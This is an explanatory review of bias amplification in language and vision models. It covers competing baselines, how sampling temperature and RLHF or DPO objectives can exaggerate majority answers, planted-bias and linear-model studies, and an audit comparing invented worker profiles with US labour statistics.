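# Bias amplification in language models: documented cases and the search for the cause

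## What bias amplification means and where in a language model it could arise

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Of the patients whose gender it stated, 97% were women. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compares this result with a 1980 estimate that about 66% of real patients are women.

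Researchers use "bias amplification" to mean that a model's output is more skewed against or towards a social group than some baseline, which is whatever they compare the output with. The skew concerns a group attribute, a social category such as gender, race or age that a text states or implies. The baseline need not be fair. If GPT-4 had made two in three patients women, matching the real proportion, its output would have been skewed but would not have amplified the bias. Many people would still object to a model that exactly reproduced the sex ratio of engineering. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which compared invented workers with US labour statistics, treats those statistics as a description of the workforce, not as an ideal. Amplification refers only to the skew beyond the baseline. For example, a medical student who learned from GPT-4's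 practice cases would see a much higher proportion of women than there is among real patients.

### Four baselines

The word covers four different comparisons, and a result under one of them tells little about the other three.

The strictest definition compares a model's output with its training data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for English language learners, defines amplification as the gap between groups in the model's predictions minus the gap in the labelled data. Only this kind of comparison can show what the learning process added, because it subtracts what was already in the data.

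Comparing a model's output with population statistics, such as employment figures or disease prevalence, can show whether the output gives readers a false picture of the world, but not whether the model added the skew or copied it from its training text.

Researchers can also ask a model and people the same question, as Zack and colleagues did when they compared GPT-4's ratings of heart tests with those of cardiologists. The result depends on which people answer and how candid they are. A model may look more prejudiced than survey respondents partly because respondents are careful about what they write down.

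The remaining baseline is an earlier model. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) has the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B generate biographies, trains it further on this synthetic data (model-written text used for training), and tests for bias as the cycle repeats. Other researchers compare successive commercial releases, but these usually differ in data, size and training method at once, so a bias that grows from one release to the next has many possible causes.

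The verdicts can differ widely. Suppose a model writes 1,000 short profiles of architects, 300 of which describe women.

| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Women in the output | Skew towards men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training text about architects | 25% | 30% | Smaller than the baseline |
| Architects in the workforce | 40% | 30% | Larger: amplification |
| Profiles that people wrote on request | 30% | 30% | Unchanged |
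| Profiles from the previous model | 35% | 30% | Larger: amplification |

A critic and the developer could both be right if the critic reported that the model lowers the share of women by ten points and the developer replied that the model is less skewed than its training text.

Something similar happens in practice. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied OLMo 7B, a model whose makers published its training text, a collection called Dolma. Across 220 occupations they measured the average distance from an even split between men and women. It was 0.25 in a sample of the training text, where only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. Output from the model before its assistant training scored 0.35, which is amplification by the training-data baseline. OLMo 7B Instruct, the finished assistant, scored 0.25 again, and yet it over-represented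 women in most occupations. A score that records only the size of a skew treats the training text and the assistant as equals, although they lean in opposite directions. (The comparison between the two versions is also a little rough, since the unfinished model needed sentences to complete and the assistant needed questions.)

Nobody outside the company can run this test on a commercial model. Thaler and colleagues note that restricted access to training data had hampered earlier attempts to connect bias in text with bias in output. Being able to download a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, does not solve the problem, because the training text does not come with them. The main exceptions are research models such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a family of 16 models that all learned from public data in the same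 order, with 154 saved snapshots of each. Even with open data, researchers can only estimate the bias in the text. Dolma, OLMo's training data, contains three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so Thaler and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents per occupation and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the job title.

### From text collection to prompt

A developer begins by collecting text, mostly from the web. Some of the skew in this text comes from who gets written about. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are of women, according to a count that Thaler and colleagues cite. Skew also comes from what writers choose to mention. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examined the captions of web pictures and found an explicit gender word in 68% of the captions for female mechanics and 30%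 of those for male mechanics. People spell out gender when it surprises them, so a count of gendered words near "mechanic" will overstate the share of mechanics who are women.

The developer uses this text to train a base model, which takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If "she" follows a certain phrase in 80% of cases, an ideal base model would give "she" a probability of 80%. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes this stage as learning a distribution that matches the data. An ideal base model would therefore reproduce every skew in its text without amplifying it. Real models fall short of this ideal, and one could rely on a group attribute more than the text warrants when the other clues in a passage are rare or hard to use.

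The evidence that the text matters at this stage is experimental as well as correlational. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of Pythia's training, and in another run the last 21%, after changing most masculine pronouns in the data to feminine ones. Bias scores fell on the benchmark they had targeted.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For OLMo 3, a later model in the same family, this takes three steps. Developers fine-tune the base model on about 2.1 million examples of requests with good responses. They then train it on pairs of responses with the better one marked, and finally on tasks, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check. Both the example responses and the preferences may carry a skew. A skew can also grow during post-training without any obvious source in the examples. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*,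 Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 7B write about workers of unstated gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first step, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The fine-tuning examples contained only 7.7% more female than male words, a difference Gadhia and colleagues judge too small to explain the shift.

Preference training can turn a majority preference into near-unanimous output. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that, when groups of people want different answers, the standard method can produce the majority's answer at a rate far above the majority's share of the population. Real models differ in how much variety they lose and at which stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), two lines of models went through the same three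 training steps, but one lost most of its variety in fine-tuning and the other in preference training.

After training, the model outputs probabilities, and a sampling procedure picks a token from them. The procedure's main setting is temperature, and the lower it is, the more the procedure favours likely tokens. Suppose the model gives "female" 66% and "male" 34%. At temperature 1 the procedure picks "female" 66% of the time. At 0.5 the share rises to 79%, at 0.2 to about 96%, and at zero to 100%. Sampling alone could therefore produce GPT-4's result from accurate probabilities, but that does not seem to be what happened. Zack and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1 and saw little difference. Since the output at temperature 1 follows the model's own probabilities, those must already have been lopsided.

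The prompt, the text that a user sends, is the last place where bias can be amplified. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated two versions of tweets with the same meaning, one of them in African American English. The models penalised the dialect more when they saw both versions together than when they rated each tweet alone. Only the prompt changed between the two conditions, not the models' weights. Any measurement of a model's bias is therefore specific to the prompt used.

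### Components of the network

All these steps act on one network, and some researchers look for the skew inside it. The network is a stack of layers and has a long list of numbers for each token's position. Each layer takes in these lists and updates them, and the last layer turns them into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. For example, in "The nurse said that she", a head might carry information about "nurse" to the position just before the pronoun. The smallest Pythia model has 48 heads (6 layers of 8) and the largest has 1,440 (36 layers of 40). The MLP transforms the information at each position separately. Its units are called neurons, and each produces a single number that depends on the input.

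Activation patching is an experiment on these parts in which a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Ahsan and colleagues took the MLP value at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted it at layer 18 of OLMo-7B-Instruct while the model processed a request to invent a patient with multiple sclerosis. The value was ineffective at its original strength, but when they doubled it, every patient the model invented was a man.

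In ablation, the researcher switches off a component instead of replacing it, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and observes the effect. If the skew shrinks while the model otherwise behaves as before, the component was contributing to the skew.

Both methods need access to the model's internals, which is why Ahsan and colleagues worked on OLMo although the original finding concerned GPT-4. Both methods also examine the model after training, so a successful patch shows that a certain layer carries information about gender but not which text or training step put it there.

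### Amplifier, mirror or typical example

Psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how to interpret the documented cases. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (July 2026) made the most forceful statement on one side in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a commentary with no new data. They hold that models have absorbed and exaggerated the biases of the people who wrote their training text, and that many of these biases get worse with each new generation of models. They also think that post-training hides the problem by teaching a model to state the unbiased answer while leaving the biased association in place, where it still shapes the model's decisions when nobody names a social group.

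Researchers who argue that language models amplify bias rather than merely mirror their data point to studies that typically find larger effects in models than in the training data or the humans who produced it. Models also show biases that the data could hardly have contained. They prefer text by language models to text by people, and in selection tasks they develop preferences among invented groups whose members are equally able. People who work with a biased system also adopt its preferences. In hiring experiments, participants followed a moderately biased system almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. These researchers argue that people's decisions then enter the text and feedback used to train the next model, so the bias compounds.

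The experiments with made-up groups provide the best of these arguments, because a model cannot have copied a skew about a group that did not exist before the experiment. A direct comparison with training data also supports amplification. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tested an older type of model that fills in missing words in medical notes, and reports that 65.6% of the model's significant demographic associations contradicted the text it had learned from. The claim about training data in general is easier to challenge. Marin-Llobet and colleagues complain that outsiders did nearly all the research they cite, without access to training data or model internals. In most of that work, researchers can therefore show amplification relative to people or population statistics, but have to infer amplification relative to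 training data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask companies to open snapshots from each training stage to auditors and to keep old models available, both of which are necessary to test the claim about successive generations properly.

Apparent amplification has two rival explanations, which are easily confused. On one, the mirror reading, the model reproduces skewed text accurately and seems to amplify the bias only because its output is compared with the wrong text. Seshadri and colleagues made this case for Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from descriptions. Women appeared in a quarter of the training pictures of engineers but only a tenth of the generated ones. However, many of the training pictures of women had captions that mentioned gender, while the test prompts did not. Among training pictures whose captions gave no gender, a tenth showed women, as in the output. Across 62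 occupations, amplification initially averaged 12.57 percentage points. It fell to 8.66 when the researchers dropped captions with gender words, and to 4.35 when they also kept only the captions most similar to the prompts. When they used training captions as prompts, little amplification remained. Stable Diffusion is an image model from 2022, so the result applies to language models only by analogy. Still, anyone who claims that a model amplifies bias in its training data has to specify which part of the data is comparable to the output.

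The other explanation accepts that the output is more skewed than the data but attributes little of the difference to prejudice. A doctor asked to describe one typical patient with rheumatoid arthritis will probably describe a woman, and will do so again if asked the next day. GPT-4 received the same kind of request hundreds of times, each time without access to its other answers, and was never asked for a representative sample.

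Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, supply a mechanism. People who rate answers for preference training like familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal marks for correctness, raters still favoured the answer that a base model found more probable. The paper represents a rating as true quality plus a bonus, α times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the base model, and estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplies the probabilities. Preference training also includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. If several answers are equally good, the trained model's probability for each is then proportional to

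(probability under the base model)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Because α is positive, γ is above 1, so likely answers gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones. With γ = 5, a base model that gives women a probability of 66% becomes an assistant that gives them about 96%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.2 would have the same effect, but here training has built the change into the weights, so a user cannot undo it by setting the temperature to 1. This would fit the finding that temperature makes little difference to GPT-4's answers, though checking it would require the probabilities of GPT-4's base model.

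*Verbalized Sampling* describes a loss of variety in examples unrelated to social groups. Five requests for a joke about coffee produce the same joke each time. Asking for five jokes with their probabilities in one prompt restores the variety, and in creative writing this kind of prompt increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. If the same narrowing occurs when a model invents patients, the 97% is weak evidence of what the model has learned about arthritis. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than their target on some datasets.

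If the mirror reading is right, the excess should shrink as the comparison text becomes more like the prompts. If models give typical examples, the excess should shrink when the prompt asks for a distribution, and the majority in the output should match the real majority. If models truly amplify bias, the excess should remain under both changes. One result in *Generating the Modal Worker* is hard for all three positions to explain. Among 164 combinations of an occupation and a model, van der Linden and colleagues found 27 in which the model reversed the real majority, and 20 of those put women in the majority in occupations where most workers are men. Women are 23% of American chefs, yet GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium all made most of their chefs women. The typical chef is not a woman, and a model that exaggerated the human stereotype would have produced more men. Van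 der Linden and colleagues suspect that safety training in some of the models overcorrected.

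## Simple models in which the cause of amplification is known

The three readings are hard to test on a commercial model such as GPT-4, but with a small model, researchers can inspect the training data and retrain the model with one thing changed. They began with programs that label photographs.

### Photographs of cooks

*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, traces the term "bias amplification" to *Men Also Like Shopping*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017). Zhao's team worked with about 60,000 photographs of people engaged in 212 activities. Their model had to name both the activity and the person doing it, and it scored the two labels together, so a clue about one could affect the other. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures. When the model labelled new pictures, men made up only 16% of the cooks. (The abstract gives 33% and 68% instead,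 which appear to be the gaps between women and men before and after.)

Zhao and colleagues won the award for best long paper at EMNLP 2017, a major conference on language processing, and later researchers started from their way of measuring amplification. For an activity o and a gender g, the bias score is

b(o, g) = (pictures of o with a person of gender g) / (pictures of o with a man or a woman).

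Call the score b* in the training pictures and b̃ in the model's labels. For each activity, take the gender that was in the majority in training. Amplification is the average change in that gender's share over all N activities:

amplification = (1/N) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)].

The first three rows below come from the study. The fourth is invented, to show how a reduction in one activity offsets amplification in the others.

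| Activity | Majority in training | Share in training | Share in the model's labels | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking | Women | 0.660 | 0.840 | +0.180 |
| Serving | Women | 0.598 | 0.878 | +0.280 |
| Tuning | Men | 0.878 | 1.000 | +0.122 |
| Reading (invented) | Women | 0.600 | 0.500 | −0.100 |
| Average | | | | +0.121 |

Average amplification across all the activities was 0.050, or five percentage points, although the model amplified the bias in fewer than half of them. For 66 kinds of object in a second dataset, MS-COCO, the average was 0.036. Activities and objects that were already very lopsided in training tended to become more so. Where one gender had a share above 0.7, average amplification was 0.072 for activities and 0.081 for objects.

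Zhao and colleagues also tried to reduce amplification by adjusting the labels for a whole batch of pictures at once, so that the gender ratio for each activity stayed within five points of the training ratio where possible. This cut amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Gender from the object, or the object from gender

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined the predictions that Zhao's team had released for MS-COCO and found that the formula could get the sign wrong. It uses 50% as the neutral point, but men are 71% of the people in the collection. Men are 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the formula classes the oven as a male object, even though ovens appear disproportionately with women. The model exaggerated this link with women by labelling even fewer of the people near ovens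 as men, but the formula recorded a fall in bias of 0.10.

Suppose that 30 of 90 men and 20 of 30 women in a set of photographs are cooking, and that a model labels all of the women and none of the men as cooking. The model has made the difference between men and women as large as possible. But men were 60% of the cooks in the data and are 0% in the output, so the 2017 formula gives −0.6, which counts as a large reduction in bias.

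The formula also mixes up two kinds of mistake, since a model may guess the activity from the person or the person from the activity. Wang and Russakovsky measure them separately:

- from group to task: Δ = P(model predicts the task | group) − P(task | group)
- from task to group: Δ = P(model predicts the group | task) − P(group | task)

They keep the sign of Δ for pairs of group and task that occur together more often than chance, reverse it for pairs that occur together less often, and average over all pairs. In the cooking example, the share of women labelled as cooking rises from 2/3 to 1 and the share of men falls from 1/3 to 0. Both changes count as +1/3, so amplification from group to task is 1/3. Amplification from task to group is zero because the model made no mistakes about gender.

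This separation changed the diagnosis of a result that Zhao's team had highlighted. Men were 70% of the people with keyboards in the training pictures and 83% in the model's labels. The share rose because the model labelled too many of the people with keyboards as men, not because it wrongly detected keyboards in pictures of men, as it had seemed to. It detected keyboards in those pictures less often than it should have. The error in labelling gender was not specific to keyboards, since the model labelled 75.6% of all people as men when 71.2% were. A badly placed cut-off for the label "man" had produced nearly all of the measured amplification. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off until the overall share was right, average amplification by the 2017 formula fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The remedy that Zhao's team designed had reduced it only to 0.021.

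The same distinction applies to language models. Asking a model to describe a fictional nurse tests whether it infers gender from occupation, while asking it to rate a female applicant tests whether it infers suitability from gender. A model could amplify bias in only one direction, so a remedy for one might not help with the other.

Text also lacks the correct answers that photographs have. Nothing in "The [blank] went on a walk" determines the missing word, so researchers have to choose a baseline. Wang and Russakovsky showed how much this choice affects the result using FitBERT, a tool that fills in blanks with the early language model BERT. They had it choose pronouns for occupations, then compared the same answers with three baselines. Amplification was +0.137 compared with an even split between "he" and "she", +0.037 compared with Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text, and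 −0.125 compared with US labour statistics.

### A planted bias

A better formula can show where a model amplifies bias, but learning why is easier when researchers create the bias themselves. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) took standard collections of small pictures, randomly labeled half of the kinds of object "positive" and the other half "negative", and trained networks to predict the label. They also inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative, so that inverted pictures formed one group and normal pictures the other. Inversion is unrelated to what a picture shows, so any link between group and label was one the researchers had put there.

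Positive pictures were inverted with probability 1/2 − ε and negative pictures with probability 1/2 + ε. Whether a picture is inverted therefore carries no information about its label at ε = 0 and identifies the label with certainty at ε = 0.5.

When ε = 0.3, 80% of the inverted pictures are negative. A network that recognised every object would label 80% of the inverted pictures negative, so it would not amplify the bias. If a network could detect only whether a picture was inverted, it would be most accurate if it labelled every inverted picture negative, since that would be right 80% of the time. The 80% in the data would then become 100% in the output, simply because the network had weak evidence and had to give a single answer for each picture.

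The results during training fit this account. Networks amplified the bias most in the early stages, when they could detect inversion but were still poor at recognising objects. They were accurate from the start on pictures that fitted the planted pattern and slow to improve on the exceptions. As they got better at recognising objects, amplification declined, apart from a slight rise near the end. Hall and colleagues then swapped the two tasks, so that the network had to detect inversion and the object defined the group. Early in training, the output was now less biased than the data. They also overlaid two pictures, one determining the label and the other the group, and varied which was more visible. Networks amplified the bias when the group picture was much clearer than the label picture, and reduced it when the group picture was hard to make out.

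Other factors had less straightforward effects:

- **Bias in the data.** Amplification generally grew with the planted bias and vanished when there was no bias to amplify. In pictures of clothes it also vanished at ε = 0.5, where the bias was already complete. In CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 kinds of object, it peaked earlier and was negative at ε = 0.5, probably because the networks did not always notice the inversion.
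- **Model size.** Both the smallest and the largest networks amplified more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suspect that small networks fall back on the easiest clue, while large ones have room to learn the group as well as the object and use it to become more confident.
- **Amount of training data.** Beyond a certain point, more data meant less amplification. Very small training sets also produced little, perhaps because the networks memorised accidental details and never learned the planted pattern.
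- **Overconfidence.** A model is overconfident if, for example, it is right less than 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The relation with amplification was weak. Among larger networks the two rose together, but among small ones amplification fell as overconfidence increased.

Hall and colleagues studied only yes-or-no decisions about images, and say that language modelling needs separate work. The idea that a model uses group membership when it is the easiest clue should still apply to some text, because a name or pronoun is often easier to use than a long work history. The step from 80% to 100% applies less directly, since their networks had to choose one label per picture, while a language model can sample from its probabilities.

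### A theory for linear models

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived formulas for a model simple enough to analyse on paper. Each person in their data belongs to group 1 or group 2 and has d numerical features, drawn from a bell curve whose spread can differ between the groups. The outcome to be predicted is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, and the true weights and the amount of noise can also differ between groups.

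The model predicts a weighted sum too. Training chooses the weights that minimise

(average squared error) + λ × (sum of the squared weights).

This is ridge regression, in which λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Subramonian and colleagues imitate a neural network of adjustable size by randomly mixing the d features into m new ones and training only the weights on those, so m represents the model's size.

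Their definition of amplification differs from all those so far. Let R₁ and R₂ be the model's expected squared errors on the two groups. They compare the gap between R₁ and R₂ when one model learns from everybody with the gap when each group has a model of its own:

amplification ratio = |R₂ − R₁| for the joint model / |R₂ − R₁| for the separate models.

A ratio above 1 means amplification. For example, if separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14 and a joint model has errors of 0.10 and 0.18, the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.08, so the ratio is 2.

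The main theorem gives each group's error as the sum of two parts, one from the model's systematic error and one from the noise it has absorbed from the training labels. The theorem holds in the limit where the numbers of examples, features and model weights all become very large while their ratios stay fixed. Obtaining actual values requires solving six equations in six unknowns by computer. The predictions closely match simulations.

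According to the formulas, a joint model can widen the gap even when the two groups are equally large and no feature is misleadingly associated with either of them. This tends to happen when the features and the model's weights both outnumber the examples. Training longer or lowering λ widens the gap in a model with more weights than examples, but usually narrows it in a smaller model. Hall and colleagues saw the most amplification early in training, which seems to contradict this, but they measured how often a network assigned a label, not how large its errors were.

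Subramonian and colleagues also tested a more realistic network on coloured handwritten digits. They gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Separate networks for the two colours differed considerably in error. A joint network reduced this gap, as the theory predicts. It did about equally well on both colours because it also learned about the green digits from the cleaner red examples.

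This setup is much simpler than a language model. The features are roughly bell-shaped, every step is linear, and the network's internal features are random, whereas a language model learns its own. Subramonian and colleagues cite a proof that such a model often cannot learn even a single neuron of a standard nonlinear type. The ratio also measures gaps in error, so it cannot explain why 97% of the arthritis patients GPT-4 generated were women. The analysis does establish that a model's size and the length of its training can change how a bias appears when the data stay the same.

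### Temperature and reward can produce the same skew

In generated text, the sampling method alone can amplify a bias. Suppose that a calibrated base model writes about an occupation and gives "woman" a probability of 70% and "man" 30%, exactly as in its training text. The odds of "woman" are 70/30 = 2.33. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them to 5.44, or 84.5% women. Always taking the most likely token gives 100% women.

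If the temperature instead stays at 1 and post-training multiplies the odds of "woman" by exp(0.847), or 2.33, the odds are again 5.44, a probability of 84.5%.

This multiplication follows from the standard objective for training on human ratings. A reward r scores each answer, and training looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones. Let q be the base model's probability of "woman" and p the trained model's. With only two possible answers, training maximises

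p·r(woman) + (1 − p)·r(man) − β·[p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

At the maximum the derivative with respect to p is zero:

r(woman) − r(man) − β·[log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))] = 0.

Rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp([r(woman) − r(man)]/β).

The trained odds are the base model's odds times a factor that depends on the difference in reward. For a factor of exp(0.847), that difference must be 0.847 × β, so a difference of about 0.085 is enough when β is 0.1.

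An observer who sees 84.5% in a single occupation cannot tell whether the temperature or the reward caused it. Observing more occupations helps if the reward preference for women is the same in all of them.

| Base model's share of women | Temperature 0.5 | Same preference for women everywhere | Preference that varies by occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
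| 30% | 15.5% | 50% | 15.5% |

A low temperature multiplies the log-odds by a factor above 1, which pushes every occupation further towards its own majority. A constant preference adds the same amount to the log-odds of every occupation, which moves them all towards women and, in the last row, removes the skew altogether. Researchers who regress a model's output on labour statistics rely on a similar distinction between stereotype exaggeration (a slope above 1) and a uniform shift (about the same change in every occupation).

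The last column shows the limits of this test. If the reward favours women by 0.847 × β in the 70% occupation, men by the same amount in the 30% occupation, and neither in the 50% one, the results are identical to those of a temperature of 0.5. In general, a reward difference of

β × (1/T − 1) × log(q/(1 − q))

imitates temperature T in every occupation at once, so adding more occupations no longer helps. This is a case of non-identifiability: the data fit several explanations equally well.

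This case is realistic. Zhang and colleagues found that human raters give familiar text a bonus, which has exactly this form because it grows with the logarithm of an answer's probability under the base model. The bonus can amplify the bias even if the raters have no opinion about women in any occupation.

Researchers who control the temperature can rule it out as a cause by setting it to 1, as Zack and colleagues did with GPT-4. They still cannot distinguish the effect of the reward from a skew that the base model already had.

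In real text, models also often convey gender through a first name rather than a choice between two words, and temperature acts on the probability of each token rather than the total for each gender. Suppose a model gives twelve women's names 5% each and two men's names 20% each, so that 60% of its characters are women. At a temperature of 0.5, the weight of each woman's name becomes 0.05² = 0.0025 and that of each man's name 0.2² = 0.04. The women's names now total 0.03 and the men's 0.08, so the share of women drops to 27%. A lower temperature can therefore reverse a majority if the majority's names are more varied.

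### Preference collapse

The reward itself comes from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward that reproduces their choices. Under the usual statistical model, if a share s of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the difference in reward is log(s/(1 − s)). Putting this into the formula above gives

trained odds of A = base model's odds of A × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β).

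Both factors on the right can distort what the raters wanted.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that even with β = 1 and a reward that represents the raters perfectly, the trained model matches the raters' preferences only if the base model gave the answers equal probability. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer A but the base model gives it only 1% of the probability that A and B share. After training, A has just 2.3%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the trained model's answers almost never reflect a minority preference, preference collapse. They found the conditions for it in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta. When either model generated two answers to the same prompt, it often gave one a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward was much more evenly divided. Differences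 in length may be part of the reason, since every additional token lowers an answer's probability.

The exponent 1/β amplifies the raters' majority preference even if the base model is indifferent. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. With β = 0.1, an answer preferred by 80% of raters makes up 99.9999% of the model's answers. A 51% majority becomes 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51%. The same calculation applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, a model trained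 with DPO repeatedly used the same name, gender and family relationship.

These figures describe the optimum, and training may stop well before that. The optimum need not be more lopsided than human answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that this depends on the reward, the base model and the human answers used for comparison. In the table above, a constant preference for women brought the 30% occupation to an even split.

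Both groups propose changing the objective. For plausible answers, Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the optimum matches the raters' preferences. In their experiments, the distance between the model's preferences and those implied by the reward fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* splits the penalty in two, so that developers can control variety separately from closeness to the base model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, this produced more varied answers with less loss of quality than raising the temperature did.

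The closest equivalent of Hall's planted bias in language models comes from Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and training always favoured the same side. Models fine-tuned on the favoured answers chose that side on nearly all new questions before completing one pass through the training data, even on questions about work and family, which were left out of training. The models also gradually lost the ability to take the other side when told to. In tests with RLHF on Llama-3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, this loss was greater when the penalty for diverging from the base model was weaker.

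One-sided answers are not amplification in themselves, because the training signal was also one-sided. The spread to untrained topics matters more here. If preferences about gender spread in the same way, ratings that favoured women in a few occupations could shift the output for many others, which would make the constant preference in the table a realistic possibility.

A skew can arise even when the reward is neutral. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) examined GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers and reinforces the ones that score best. In a toy problem with three equally correct answers, a model that began by giving them equal probability ended up producing only one. By chance, one answer comes up more often in a sample and gets more reinforcement, which makes it more likely to come up next time. An answer too rare to appear in most samples hardly ever recovers. *Preserving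 Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) found the same with two sets of equally rewarded answers, which stayed in balance only in the limit of infinitely large samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that poorly specified rewards and badly tuned penalties do not fully explain it.

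These experiments concern answers to problems, not social groups. If chance had the same effect on gender, two training runs that started from an even split could end with opposite majorities, whereas a preference in the ratings would push both runs the same way. Repeating the training would then show which cause was at work. But in the toy problem, the more the model leaned towards one answer at the start, the faster and more predictably it collapsed. If the base model already favours one gender for an occupation, repeated runs would probably agree whatever the cause.

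## Invented workers compared with labour statistics

Outsiders can ask GPT-4 or Gemini to invent thousands of people and compare the results with official statistics, even though they cannot retrain either model with one thing changed. Occupations suit this method because governments publish the demographic make-up of each one, and there are enough occupations to distinguish a uniform shift from an exaggeration of stereotypes.

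### Profiles for 41 occupations

Van der Linden and colleagues, who presented their audit at the FAccT conference in June 2026, used the same short prompt to ask four models for a profile of someone in a given occupation in the United States. The models had to give each worker's name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. Each request started a new conversation, so a model could not balance one worker against another, and the temperature stayed at the provider's default. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each wrote 10,000 profiles for each of 41 occupations, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 1,000 per occupation. The paper reports a total of over 1.5 million profiles, although these numbers add up to about 1.27 million. The audit compared the profiles with the 2023 employment survey of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which limited the comparison to men and women and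 to White, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers.

Two measures describe how varied the profiles for an occupation are. The top-1 share is the proportion that falls into the most common category. Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p × log₂(p),

where p is the share of each category. It is zero if all the profiles fall into one category and highest if the categories are equally common, which gives 1 for two genders and 2 for four racial groups. A split of 60 to 40 has an entropy of 0.97, and a split of 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.47.

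By either measure, most of the models hardly varied gender. In the median occupation, the most common gender made up 100% of workers for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini. Average entropy ranged from 0.15 for Mistral to 0.45 for Gemini, compared with 0.66 in the real workforce. Race varied more, and the most common race in the median occupation made up between 62% of workers for Gemini and 97% for DeepSeek. Gemini's average entropy for race was 1.26, almost the same as the 1.32 in the labour statistics. But similar entropy does not mean a similar racial mix, and Gemini also had the largest shortage of White workers.

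To find out which groups gained and lost, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve for each group:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + β × (x − m).

Here x is the group's real share of an occupation, p is its share of the model's profiles, and m is the median of x across occupations. The left-hand side is the log-odds, or logit, of p. Using log-odds keeps the predicted share between 0 and 100%.

The intercept α sets the predicted share for an occupation at the median real share, m, so it measures the uniform shift. For women, m is about 36%, and α is −0.85 when all four models are pooled. The predicted share of women in such an occupation is 1/(1 + e^0.85) = 29.9%, which is 6.1 points below the real share.

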